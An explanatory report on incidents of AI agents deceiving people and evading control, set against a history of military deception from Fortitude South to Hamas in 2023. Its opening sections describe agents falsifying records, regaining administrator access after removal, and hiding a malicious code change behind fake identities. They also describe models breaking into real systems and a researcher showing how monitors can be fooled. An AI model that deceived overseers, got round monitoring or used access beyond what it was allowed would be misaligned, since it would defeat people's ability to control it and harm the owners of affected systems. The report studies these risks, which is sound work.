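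The investigators had an independent record for only one check, whether agents were missing from the data. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six. This is good evidence that few agents were missing, though the transcripts had gaps and covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. It is weaker evidence that the entries were true, because a transcript can include every message an agent sent and still misreport something else the agent did.

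The 7% figure is a minimum, because more skilful falsification would have been harder to find and the search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. They doubt they missed anything far more serious, because an agent would have had to get much better at falsifying records, and they would expect to have seen some intermediate steps. That argument is reasonable for the period up to July 13 but less convincing for the message board, because OpenAI copied its contents only on July 20. By July 19, agents had enough control of the underlying system to make editing or deleting messages feasible. The investigators think major changes were unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

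### When agents deceived people

In a separate test in July, an AI agent did set out to deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and it created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

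The agent's next actions are more relevant to responders. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that when the proposed change came under public scrutiny, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The agent was altering evidence while people were examining it, which goes further than the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts. But those people were deciding whether to accept a piece of code, not trying to find an AI system or shut it down.

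The institute said this was the first time it had seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that the institute also asked for caution, because its test design and configuration encouraged the behaviour. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that it had also deliberately given the model internet access.

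The case also shows how indirect the evidence about an AI system's reasoning can be. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the smaller model appeared at one point to refuse to continue, writing that it would not help with plans involving social engineering or evading security measures. The summary then resumed. The institute took the refusal as support for its view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. That seems reasonable, but this clue to what Mythos 5 was planning came from a fault in the summary.

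Anthropic's own incidents are a useful comparison because the company found no attempt at concealment in them. By September, it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The company judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

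Even so, Anthropic at first missed one of the four incidents when it used AI to search 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The original search missed an intrusion that nobody had tried to hide, so a similar search would presumably do worse against an agent that was hiding one.

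### Has an AI system misled a search for itself?

Earlier in 2026, METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could not hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, partly because the agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an adversary than at engineering. METR also had one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks and act as a misaligned model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the systems that monitored Anthropic's agents. But those systems would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent does much of its planning in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

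The events of July mostly fit this assessment. The agents went undetected while OpenAI was not looking for them, but OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face within about a day of starting to investigate the July 19 alert. They were harder to remove than to find. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, and new agents built another two days later. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. If responders had declared success on July 6 or July 23, they would have been wrong, even though no agent had misled them.

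The agents did not act as if anyone was looking for them. When Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, some assumed the errors came from maintenance or an overloaded server and decided to wait. Most of the others had already stopped, many of them at about 01:30 on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. A defender who saw the activity fall might well have attributed the drop to the new security measures.

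No published case has shown an AI system that knew people were searching for it and planted evidence to mislead them. OpenAI's agents falsified records, but apparently to influence the scorer, and Mythos 5 hid what it had done to get code accepted. However, the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents stopped at July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. If any of the agents noticed OpenAI's search and reacted to it, the evidence would be in transcripts that the outside investigators did not examine.

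## What made feints and decoys succeed in war?

Allied troops landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944. For the next six weeks, powerful German forces stayed around Calais, about 150 miles away, waiting for a second, larger invasion that the Allies never intended to launch. The deception meant to keep them there was called Operation Fortitude South. The Germans could see where Allied troops were fighting, but they had to judge whether the main attack would come somewhere else. Responders who had found an escaped AI system in one data centre would have to make a similar judgement about the others.

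In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a 1980 study for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues propose judging a deception by whether the deceiver benefited from what the target did next. They point out that people often call a deception successful when it has changed only the target's beliefs.

### The parts of Fortitude South

Planning starts with the action that the deceiver wants from the enemy. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) sets out the US military's principles for deception, one of which is that a plan must lead an enemy decision maker to take, or not take, a specific action. Fortitude South aimed to keep the German divisions near Calais in place, because defenders who arrive quickly in strength can push a landing force back into the sea before it has secured its beachhead.

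The planners then need a false story that would make this action sensible. The Allies' story in 1944 was that the Normandy landings were a preliminary to the main invasion, which would cross the Channel at its narrowest point, near Calais. To make this believable, the Allies had to appear to have enough troops for two invasions. They had learned this from the failure of Cockade, a set of deceptions that simulated an invasion of France in 1943. German intelligence judged that Britain did not have the resources to invade that summer, and the German air force refused to be drawn into the battles of attrition that the planners wanted. In 1944 the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available for a cross-Channel invasion, so they invented enough others to double the total. Many of these belonged to the First United States Army Group, a largely fictional force in south-east England under a real and famous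 general, George Patton.

A good false story is mostly true. One deception expert whom Daniel and colleagues cite put the true share at 80 to 90 percent. The target can confirm many of the details and tends to explain away the few that don't fit. For example, the Allies really were about to invade France from England, but they lied about how many troops they had and where the main force would land.

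Fortitude South conveyed its false story to the Germans through fake radio traffic, rumours, bombing raids and simulated troop concentrations, but its most valuable channel was a group of double agents. Britain had taken control of the entire German spy network in the country. The best-known double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, who sent Germany reports from 27 sub-agents he had invented. On 9 June he reported that Patton's army group had not joined the fighting and argued that Normandy was a diversion. His message reached Hitler's headquarters, and on 10 June the German command halted armoured reinforcements bound for Normandy.

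The Germans relied on these agents partly because they had few other sources of information. Britain is an island, and German aircraft were flying fewer reconnaissance missions over it. The agents' handlers also had a financial reason to believe them, since their pay depended on how well their agents performed. The British officers who ran the double agents thought the Germans were overlooking glaring errors rather than considering that the agents had changed sides. British deceivers had a harder time in the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept sending home reports that the British had not written. The lack of contradictory reports seems to have contributed as much to Fortitude South's success as the repetition of its story.

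A deception works better through several channels than through one, because any single signal may arrive garbled or not at all, and an analyst may misread or discard it. A planner at the Allied supreme headquarters wrote in September 1944 that an enemy would react to information only if at least one other source confirmed it.

A deceiver has to hide both the real plan and the deception itself. If the Germans had learned that Patton's army group was mostly fictional, they could have ruled out a second invasion and sent their divisions to Normandy. But a deception can survive a leak. In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) found ten cases in which one side obtained detailed documents about the other's plans. The recipients believed all five sets that were planted and dismissed four of the five that were genuine. Ten cases are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that a target may dismiss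 genuine plans because they seem too good to be true.

Deceivers also need feedback, because they cannot ask the enemy what he believes. The Allies had unusually good feedback from Ultra, the intelligence Britain got by decrypting German messages. John Bevan, who was in charge of British deception, gave Ultra full credit for making it possible to sustain the more complicated stories. American codebreakers were also reading the messages of Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. Shortly before the invasion, Oshima reported that Hitler believed the Allies had about 80 divisions ready in Britain and expected them to land in places such as Normandy before making their main attack across the Strait of Dover. Hitler's figure was about twice the true one, so the planners could see that he was counting their invented divisions.

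Lastly, the enemy has to act at the right time. Ryan and Singer note that planners must allow for the time the enemy needs to collect and analyse intelligence, reach a decision and carry it out. Pujol's message arrived while the Germans were deciding where to send their reserves. Had it arrived a few days later, the armoured units might already have been in Normandy. The Allied planners had expected the story to collapse soon after the landings, once the Germans saw how large the Normandy force was. When evidence showed that the Germans still expected an attack at Calais, the planners kept the story going for nearly two months.

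### Did Fortitude South keep the Germans at Calais?

By Whaley's count, Fortitude South held 19 German divisions near Calais until 66 days after the landings. Only three understrength divisions were in Normandy to meet the eight Allied divisions that arrived on the first day. He estimates that all the deceptions supporting the invasion occupied perhaps 2,000 people, many of them part-time and none from front-line combat units. If Fortitude South really did immobilise 19 divisions, it did so with very few people.

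Some historians, including Craig Bickell and Mary Kathryn Barbier, doubt that the deception made so much difference. Calais was the obvious place to invade, and the Germans had concentrated their forces and fortifications there for their own reasons. Some of the divisions had little transport, and Allied bombing had wrecked the railways and bridges they would have used to reach Normandy. They may have stayed because they were deceived, because they couldn't move, or because they were keeping to their original plan.

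The record of Cockade supports the doubters. Whaley credited it with tying down perhaps 30 German divisions in western Europe during 1943. But Daniel and colleagues, who wrote after Britain and the United States had begun to declassify their deception files, describe the German response as disappointing. Germany did not reinforce the French coast, and its troops kept leaving for the eastern front. The number of divisions that stayed in France does not show how many would have left without the deception.

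The evidence for Fortitude South is better because it includes a change of orders. On 10 June the German command stopped a movement already under way, shortly after receiving a report from Pujol that gave a reason to stop it. Other reports may have contributed, so the decision can't be attributed to Pujol alone. The persistence of the German belief is also evidence. Geography explains why the Germans expected an attack at Calais in May, but it explains less well why they still expected one in July, when a huge Allied army was fighting in Normandy. By then the expectation made sense only if the Allies had another large army in England, and the Allies had invented that army.

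Fortitude South therefore probably prolonged an existing mistake, and nobody can say with confidence how many divisions it held in place or for how many days. Roger Hesketh, one of its planners, was careful not to overstate its effect. In his report on the operation, he recalled Aesop's fable of the fly that sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust the wheels raised.

### Confusing the enemy or offering one wrong answer

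Daniel and colleagues distinguish two types of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, so it may delay a decision while waiting for better information, or spread its forces thinly to cover every possibility. Misleading deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive, so the target concentrates its forces in the wrong place.

Plan Bodyguard, the wider scheme to which Fortitude South belonged, worked largely by increasing ambiguity. It threatened Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more plausible than others, but the threats contributed to their decision to keep troops in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France. Germany's deception before it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 was a much purer case of misleading deception. Stalin expected Hitler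 to issue an ultimatum before any attack, and the Germans encouraged this belief. Dozens of clues to the real plan reached the Soviets, but Stalin explained them away.

Few deceptions mislead a target completely, because prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility. One analysis places Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way from utter confusion to complete misdirection. The Germans were fairly sure that the main attack would come at Calais but kept forces all along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. A deception that misleads at first can also leave the target merely uncertain if the target delays the choice the deceiver wants.

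Whaley considered misleading deception the ideal, since it makes the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". But he warned that if the deceiver offers only one false alternative, an enemy who rejects it will probably expect the real attack. He therefore recommended adding a second false alternative, so that an enemy who rejected the preferred lie would still have to guess between the truth and another lie.

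A deception can also be about timing. For the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, British planners simulated threats to other places in the Mediterranean, then twice pretended to postpone the fake invasions. German testimony suggests that this left commanders confused about when and where to expect an attack.

At El Alamein in Egypt, the British Eighth Army planned to attack in the north on 23 October 1942. Operation Bertram was meant to persuade the German and Italian commanders that the attack would come in the south, and not until November.

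To hide the preparations in the north, the British parked lorries where the tanks would later assemble and left them there long enough for enemy airmen to get used to them. The tanks then replaced the lorries at night, under canvas covers that made them look like lorries from the air. Dummy tanks filled the positions the real ones had left, so photographs seemed to show that nothing had moved.

In the south, the British pretended to build a water pipeline. Workers dug a trench, laid fake pipe made from old petrol cans, then filled in the trench at night and moved the same pipe to the next stretch. Enemy airmen could measure the pipeline's progress, and at that rate it would not be finished until early November. An army preparing to fight in the desert would presumably wait for its water, so the enemy could infer when the attack would come as well as where. Working out the date for themselves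 probably made it more convincing than a rumour would have been.

The attack on 23 October achieved surprise. The German commander, Erwin Rommel, was on sick leave in Europe, and one of his two German armoured divisions stayed in the south for the first few days. A fuel shortage had also encouraged the Germans to divide their armour between north and south before the battle, because they could not count on moving it later. The British had roughly twice as many soldiers and tanks as their opponents, yet they still needed about twelve days of hard fighting and suffered some 13,500 casualties. Bertram probably delayed the German response and saved British lives, but the British would likely have won without it.

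### How often has deception led to surprise?

Famous examples such as Fortitude South and Bertram are a poor guide to how well deception usually works, because people write more books about successes than failures. Whaley tried to do better by comparing 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. The sample included all 68 cases Whaley could find of strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, campaign or major battle, along with 47 selected tactical examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception.

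Deception was used in 56 of 67 strategic cases, and 49 of those 56 (about 88%) ended in surprise. In the other 11 cases, surprise occurred without deception. These figures leave out one strategic case that came too late for most of his calculations. In the tactical examples, 25 of 28 deceptions ended in surprise, though surprise without deception was much more common there.

A commander cannot use these percentages to estimate how much deception would raise the chance of surprise. Whaley's strategic list included only operations that involved surprise or deception, so it left out every attack that had neither. He chose the 53 comparison cases himself and acknowledged that they were not a random sample.

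His search method is another problem. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley wrote that only six of his cases came to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. He also treated very unequal casualties as a clue to surprise or deception. This was a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it meant that he searched hardest in operations that had gone well and could easily have missed deceptions that fooled nobody.

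In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington avoided some of this bias by randomly sampling 40 historical battles. Deception appeared in 30–53% of them, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%. That suggests deception is common in war but far from universal. These figures don't measure how often deception works.

The same selection bias affects Whaley's casualty figures. He compared the losses of the side that began each operation with those of its opponent, counting prisoners as casualties. Across all cases with data, the average ratio was 1 to 14.5 when the attacker achieved surprise and 1 to 1.7 otherwise. A few mass surrenders accounted for much of that difference. After he removed the most extreme tenth of cases, the averages fell to 1 to 5.3 and 1 to 1.1. The table divides the remaining cases further.

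| What happened | Cases | Opponent's casualties for each one suffered by the initiator |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

The failed deceptions had a casualty ratio close to that of operations with no deception at all, as one would expect if deception helps mainly by producing surprise, but there were only five of them. The larger gap, between surprise with deception and surprise without it, may partly reflect the quality of the attackers, since a staff that can organise a good deception is probably also good at planning supplies and artillery. Whaley accepted that his comparisons could not prove causation.

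Material superiority could also explain the successes, and this can be partly checked with his data. In the operations after the First World War that succeeded with surprise, attackers had an average local advantage of only 1.1 or 1.2 to 1. Attackers who failed without surprise were slightly outnumbered, at 0.9 to 1. That difference seems too small to account for such different results, though head counts leave out air power, training and the quality of weapons. Deception may also create a local advantage, if it leads the enemy to send troops elsewhere.

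Ronald Sherwin later analysed 93 strategic deceptions from Whaley's larger database, which covered 232 battles in 20 wars between 1914 and 1973. Because all 93 cases involved deception, they can help to compare different kinds of deception but can't show how attackers fare without it. They also aren't an independent check on Whaley's findings, since he collected the data for both studies.

### How many false threats are enough?

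In Whaley's cases, the more places an attacker threatened, the more often the location of the attack surprised the defender. The defender was not surprised about the location in 23 of 49 cases with one threatened place, 8 of 30 with two, and 4 of 26 with three or four. In all seven cases with five or more, the location came as at least a partial surprise.

The benefit diminished quickly in another respect. Attackers who used one or two feints tended to have a larger numerical advantage at the point of the real attack, but going beyond two added little. Each extra threat also needs its own false traffic, dummy equipment and planning. Whaley thought that real diversionary attacks were generally no more effective than plausible threats, and that commanders should use them more sparingly because they cost lives. (He reserved the word "feint" for threats without an attack, the reverse of the current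 US definition.)

Whaley took the idea behind these figures from the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart. An attacker should choose a course that threatens two worthwhile objectives, so that the enemy must divide its forces or gamble on which one to defend. The attacker can then take whichever objective the enemy leaves weakly defended. Neither threat has to be false, which makes the misdirection very difficult to expose.

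Ukraine's 2022 offensives fit this description well. That summer, Ukrainian officials spoke openly about retaking Kherson, in the south. Russia moved experienced units there from other parts of the front, and Ukraine began its southern attack on 29 August. On 6 September, Ukrainian forces attacked in the Kharkiv region, in the north-east, where the Russian line was now thin. Within a week they had recaptured Balakliia, Kupiansk and Izium.

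Ukrainian troops fought hard in the south for more than two months and retook the city of Kherson on 11 November, so Taras Berezovets, a spokesman for a Ukrainian brigade, was at best half right when he called the talk of a southern offensive a big disinformation operation. A Russian analyst who predicted a serious attack in the south would have been right, but would still have helped cause the defeat near Kharkiv by recommending that troops go south. Russia was also short of soldiers for such a long front, so it would have been weak somewhere whatever its commanders believed.

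Drones can now deliver decoys. Ryan and Singer describe a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines. The speakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to suggest that soldiers were there. Armed ground robots and drones then attacked elsewhere and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line.

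In June 2025, the United States used real bombers as decoys. Seven B-2s flew east from Missouri with minimal communications to strike Iran's nuclear sites, while others flew west over the Pacific. Flight-tracking enthusiasts noticed the westbound aircraft, and within hours news organisations were reporting that B-2s were heading towards Guam, which spread the false story without a double agent. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the next day that only an extremely small number of planners and leaders had known about the decoy.

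Caine also said he knew of no shots fired at the strike force on its way in. But B-2s are hard to detect on radar, and Israel had already spent more than a week attacking Iran's air defences, so the bombers might have arrived as safely without a decoy. To know whether the decoy made a difference, historians would need to learn what Iranian commanders believed that night and what they would otherwise have done.

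## How did deceivers use what their targets already believed?

The planners of Fortitude South set out to reinforce a belief about Calais that Hitler and almost all his senior advisers already held, according to a US Army manual on deception hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

Deception planners use the term "Magruder's principle" for the idea that it is easier to keep an opponent believing something than to change his mind with false evidence. The name comes from *Deception Maxims*, a 1980 CIA study, and refers to the Confederate general John Magruder. At Yorktown, Virginia, in 1862, he marched a small force back and forth in view of a much larger Union army. The Union commander, George McClellan, was already inclined to think he was outnumbered, and he began a siege that delayed him by about a month.

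*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) cites figures from Whaley's strategic cases in support of Magruder's principle. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. These figures suggest that deceivers usually work with existing beliefs, but not that doing so helps them. Suppose both percentages describe the same 100 deceptions, of which nine failed. If all nine failures were among the 21 deceptions that did not exploit an existing belief, the success rate was 57% for those 21 and 100% for the other 79, which would strongly support the principle. If all nine were among the 79 that did exploit one, the success rate was 89% for those 79 and 100% for the other 21, which would count against it.

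Whaley also had to judge, long afterwards, what each target had believed before the deception. Anyone who falls for a deception ends up with a false belief, and a historian who knows what that belief was can usually find earlier signs of it. Psychology gives better reasons to accept the principle than these counts do.

### Why beliefs survive contrary evidence

Heuer applied laboratory research on perception and judgement to intelligence work. The less clear the evidence, the more people rely on their expectations to interpret it, and intelligence analysts seldom have clear evidence. An analyst who expects a military exercise will probably assume that a column of tanks is part of it.

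Early impressions are also hard to change. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, people watched pictures come slowly into focus. Those who started with a very blurred picture found it harder to recognise the subject than those who started with a clearer one. Analysts start work on a problem when the evidence is least clear, so Heuer thinks they may be at a disadvantage compared with a policymaker who first looks at it later.

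New information usually reaches analysts in small pieces, and no single piece is enough to overturn their view. According to Heuer, a classified American review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's instead of considering the accumulated evidence as a whole.

A belief can even outlast the evidence that created it. Psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, then told some that they were good at it and others that they were bad, regardless of their answers. After the researchers admitted that the scores were made up, the participants still believed what they had heard about their ability, and so did people who had only watched. This may be because people invent reasons for a result, and those reasons still seem plausible after the result is discredited.

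If this applies to espionage, a double agent's reports may keep influencing an intelligence service after it learns that the enemy controls him. An officer can tell himself that the reports were true anyway, or doubt the evidence against the agent. British intelligence once tried to expose one of its own double agents, hoping to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans kept trusting him no matter how blatantly he behaved.

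Analysts also tend to treat doubtful evidence as certain once they have judged its source reliable. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports, each with an 80% chance of being accurate, the chance that all three are accurate is only about 51%. An analyst who treats each report as certain will be far too confident in the conclusion.

Heuer acknowledges that laboratory findings may not carry over to intelligence work, and that it is hard to prove a particular bias caused a particular mistake. Experienced analysts with whom he discussed the experiments broadly agreed that the same processes affected their work, but their agreement is only modest evidence. He also notes that these biases protect a target when the deceiver needs to change the target's mind. They help the deceiver only if the target already holds a mistaken belief that the deceiver can use, so deceivers have to find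 out what the target believes.

### Mincemeat and the German fear for the Balkans

When the Allies finished their campaign in Tunisia in May 1943, Sicily was the obvious next target. But Hitler was worried about the Balkans. TimeGhost's *30 April 1943*, a post on a history forum, attributes his worry to the copper, bauxite, chrome and oil that the region had supplied to German industry. The Allies knew of his fear, perhaps through Ultra.

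The Allies' deception plan for the Mediterranean, Operation Barclay, gave Hitler reasons to go on worrying. It included fictitious attacks in France and the Balkans and a fictitious Twelfth Army, according to Valka.cz's *Operation Barclay*. As part of the deception, in Operation Mincemeat, British intelligence officers dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines major and gave it papers indicating that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia. They put the body into the sea off southern Spain, as if the major had died in a plane crash. Spain was officially neutral, but its officials passed the papers to the Germans, as the British had hoped. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* recounts that even the planners repeatedly doubted that this would work.

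The most important paper was a private letter from Archibald Nye, a senior British general. It indicated that Greece was a real target and that the Allies would only pretend to attack Sicily. A German officer who believed the letter could therefore explain any preparations he later saw against Sicily as part of the pretence, and stronger evidence would make the pretence seem more thorough.

Sky History credits Operation Mincemeat with leading Hitler to move a panzer division from France to Greece, double the troops in Sardinia, and send seven more divisions to Greece and ten to the Balkans. It also notes that Operation Barclay had already made him suspect an attack on the Balkans when the body came ashore.

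That makes it difficult to say how much effect the corpse had. Germany had other reasons to reinforce the region, since Italian troops garrisoned much of it and Italy looked likely to leave the war. The Germans also hadn't ruled out Sicily, and had two divisions on the island when the Allies landed on 10 July. Mincemeat probably made Hitler more confident of something he already feared and gave him a reason to discount signs of an attack on Sicily, but most of the troop movements might have happened without it.

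### Stalin and the ultimatum that never came

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million men. Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings, according to one count repeated in Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*.

Stalin assumed that Hitler would defeat Britain before turning east, because Germany had lost the First World War after fighting on two fronts. Germany also depended on Soviet supplies, which an invasion would put at risk. *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* (Haslam, 2000) reviews Gabriel Gorodetsky's finding that Stalin trusted this kind of deduction over his agents' reports. Stalin expected that if Hitler wanted Ukraine or the Caucasian oil fields, he would demand them before attacking. In *When Stalin Faced Hitler*, an essay republished by Anixneuseis, the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that Stalin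 planned to prolong the negotiations until it was too late in the year for Germany to invade.

As far as anyone knows, the Germans had no source inside Stalin's office. But they suspected that Soviet spies were everywhere, so they could spread a rumour and expect it to reach him. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2018), Kotkin said that they chose stories to fit Stalin's psychology. Soviet behaviour would also have given them a good idea of what he thought. He let German aircraft photograph his airfields and forbade his own aircraft to fly near the border, which suggested that he feared provoking a war by accident. On 18 June, four days before the invasion, the Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, noted in his diary that the Soviet foreign minister had asked to visit Berlin, and called the request naive. The Soviet government evidently still hoped to negotiate.

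The Germans could not hide an army of that size, so they provided explanations for it. Early in 1941 Hitler ordered that the build-up in the east should look like a feint for Sea Lion, his plan to invade Britain, and for the campaign in Greece. The order appears in a Nuremberg trial transcript hosted by PHDN (1945). Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived* describes two operations, Shark and Harpoon, in which the German high command simulated preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway. Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler told Stalin that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing, and gave his word of honour that he would not attack. Steury thinks the letters are hard to dismiss, though some people may question their authenticity.

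Later the Germans spread a story that the troops in south-eastern Europe were going to attack the British in the Middle East. Finally they suggested that the army was there to intimidate Stalin into making concessions. This last story was the most useful because it was consistent with almost everything Soviet spies could observe. Blackmail, like an invasion, would require real tanks and fuel dumps near the border. Each new report of German strength therefore fitted both explanations, and Stalin already preferred to believe it was blackmail.

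Stalin explained away the other evidence too. Intelligence reports had given 14 dates for the German attack, and all of them had passed without one. Britain and the United States wanted him to fight Germany, so he treated their warnings as self-interested. When his ambassador in Berlin finally concluded that an invasion was imminent, Stalin remarked that the man was not very clever. On the evening before the invasion, a German soldier crossed the border to say that the attack would come within hours. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the soldier to provoke a conflict.

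Soviet military intelligence estimated that about 120 of Germany's 285 divisions faced the Soviet Union and slightly more faced Britain. An army divided that way could plausibly have been preparing to attack either country. In fact, about 200 divisions were in position to attack the Soviet Union, some presumably from Germany's allies.

Stalin knew that the Germans were feeding him lies, and this made his position worse. His reports mixed accurate intelligence with falsehoods, and he could not tell which was which. Kotkin writes that Stalin labelled as disinformation whatever he chose not to believe. Heuer warns that people who become more alert to deception trust all their evidence less, so they rely more on what they already think. They are then likely to reject the evidence that doesn't fit, which may be the only true part.

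Stalin's own decisions, in which the Germans had no part, had also made it dangerous to correct him. Ivan Proskurov, a head of military intelligence, insisted on telling him the truth, and Stalin had him shot in October 1941. Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. Haslam adds that Stalin had executed the best of his foreign intelligence officers, so Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940.

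### Egypt's exercises in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This assumption was so well established that people called it "the Concept". The Agranat Commission, which investigated for the Israeli government why intelligence had failed to anticipate the attack, blamed the intelligence chiefs' persistent belief in the Concept.

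The Concept began as good intelligence. Ashraf Marwan, an Israeli source close to Egypt's leadership, supplied documents describing the weapons Egypt thought it needed and was requesting from the Soviet Union. But in late 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a more limited war without them. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay close to it, where its anti-aircraft missiles could keep the Israeli air force away. Israeli analysts still kept watching for the aircraft Egypt had requested.

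Israeli leaders said in public that they thought Egypt was too weak to attack, so Egyptian planners could learn this without a spy. It is less clear whether they knew the exact form of the Concept. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later argued that Marwan was a double agent who had helped plant it. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, rejects this, and Marwan did warn Israel the night before the attack.

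Egypt reinforced Israel's confidence mainly by holding repeated military exercises near the canal during 1973, calling up reservists and then sending them home. Each time, Israeli analysts saw preparations that could have meant war, but no war followed. On 1 October the Egyptian army began another supposed exercise, which concealed its final preparations for the attack.

An earlier alarm had made matters worse. In the spring, signs of an Egyptian attack led Israel to raise its readiness and call up some reservists, which cost millions of dollars. Zeira had said war was unlikely, and his reputation rose when he turned out to be right. In October, the people who had taken the threat seriously remembered what seemed an expensive mistake. Sadat later claimed that he had caused the alarm on purpose. Other accounts suggest he had considered a real attack and postponed it, in which case the alarm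 may have been justified.

Heuer describes this sort of conditioning as a way to defeat even people whose job is to watch for an attack. These people usually overestimate the chance of an attack because they have been trained to imagine one. After several false alarms, they also remember times when no attack followed, which can lower their estimate.

By October there was plenty of contrary evidence. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in late September. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote at the start of October that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the report on. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. The evacuation was hard to reconcile with an exercise and worried Israeli leaders. Military intelligence still rated war as unlikely on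 5 October. Israel did not begin a general mobilisation until the morning of the attack, after Marwan's warning.

Four years later, Israeli military intelligence made the opposite mistake. When Sadat announced in November 1977 that he would visit Jerusalem, it judged that he was most likely hiding preparations for another attack. The visit was genuine and led to a peace treaty. Heuer thinks such errors may be common but receive less attention because historians seldom study deceptions that did not happen. He also warns that a suspected deception is almost impossible to disprove, since a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the plot. The CIA confined Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years while its staff argued about whether he was a plant.

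### What Hamas concealed in 2023 and what Israel already knew

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli army and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published summaries of their inquiries in early 2025. Each was investigating itself, though neither summary was flattering.

The Israeli army found that it had misread Hamas for years. It had believed that Israel had deterred Hamas from a major war, that Hamas mainly wanted to govern Gaza and improve its economy, and that any raid across the border would be small. Hamas encouraged the first two beliefs by staying out of the fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and by seeking more permits for Gazans to work in Israel. It also kept the timing of its attack secret from almost all its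 members.

That restraint misled Israel about what Hamas intended. Israel's error about what Hamas could do had a different cause. Israeli intelligence had a version of the attack plan, code-named Jericho Wall, which described a mass assault through the border fence, but officers regarded it as an aspiration. Shin Bet's summary acknowledged that versions had reached Israeli intelligence in 2018 and 2022, and that the service had not treated them as a threat to prepare for. The New York Times reported that an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

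Israeli officers decided for themselves that Hamas's attack plan was unrealistic, partly because they were confident in a new border barrier. Nothing published suggests that Hamas planted evidence to make the plan look unrealistic. The night before the attack, the officers noticed Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards and discussed what this could mean. Similar signs had not led to an attack before, and the officers did not put the border on full alert.

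Hamas therefore had to do much less than Egypt to deceive Israel. Egypt had to provide an innocent explanation for a large army beside the canal, whereas Hamas could avoid disturbing a belief that suited Israeli policy largely by keeping quiet.

### Did the deceivers cause these failures?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) explains the surprise attack without relying on deception. American intelligence had plenty of signs that Japan was preparing an attack in 1941, but they were mixed with a much larger number of reports that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. She called the useful signs "signals" and the rest "noise." After an attack, investigators know which reports to look for, so the signals seem much clearer than they did to the people who first received them.

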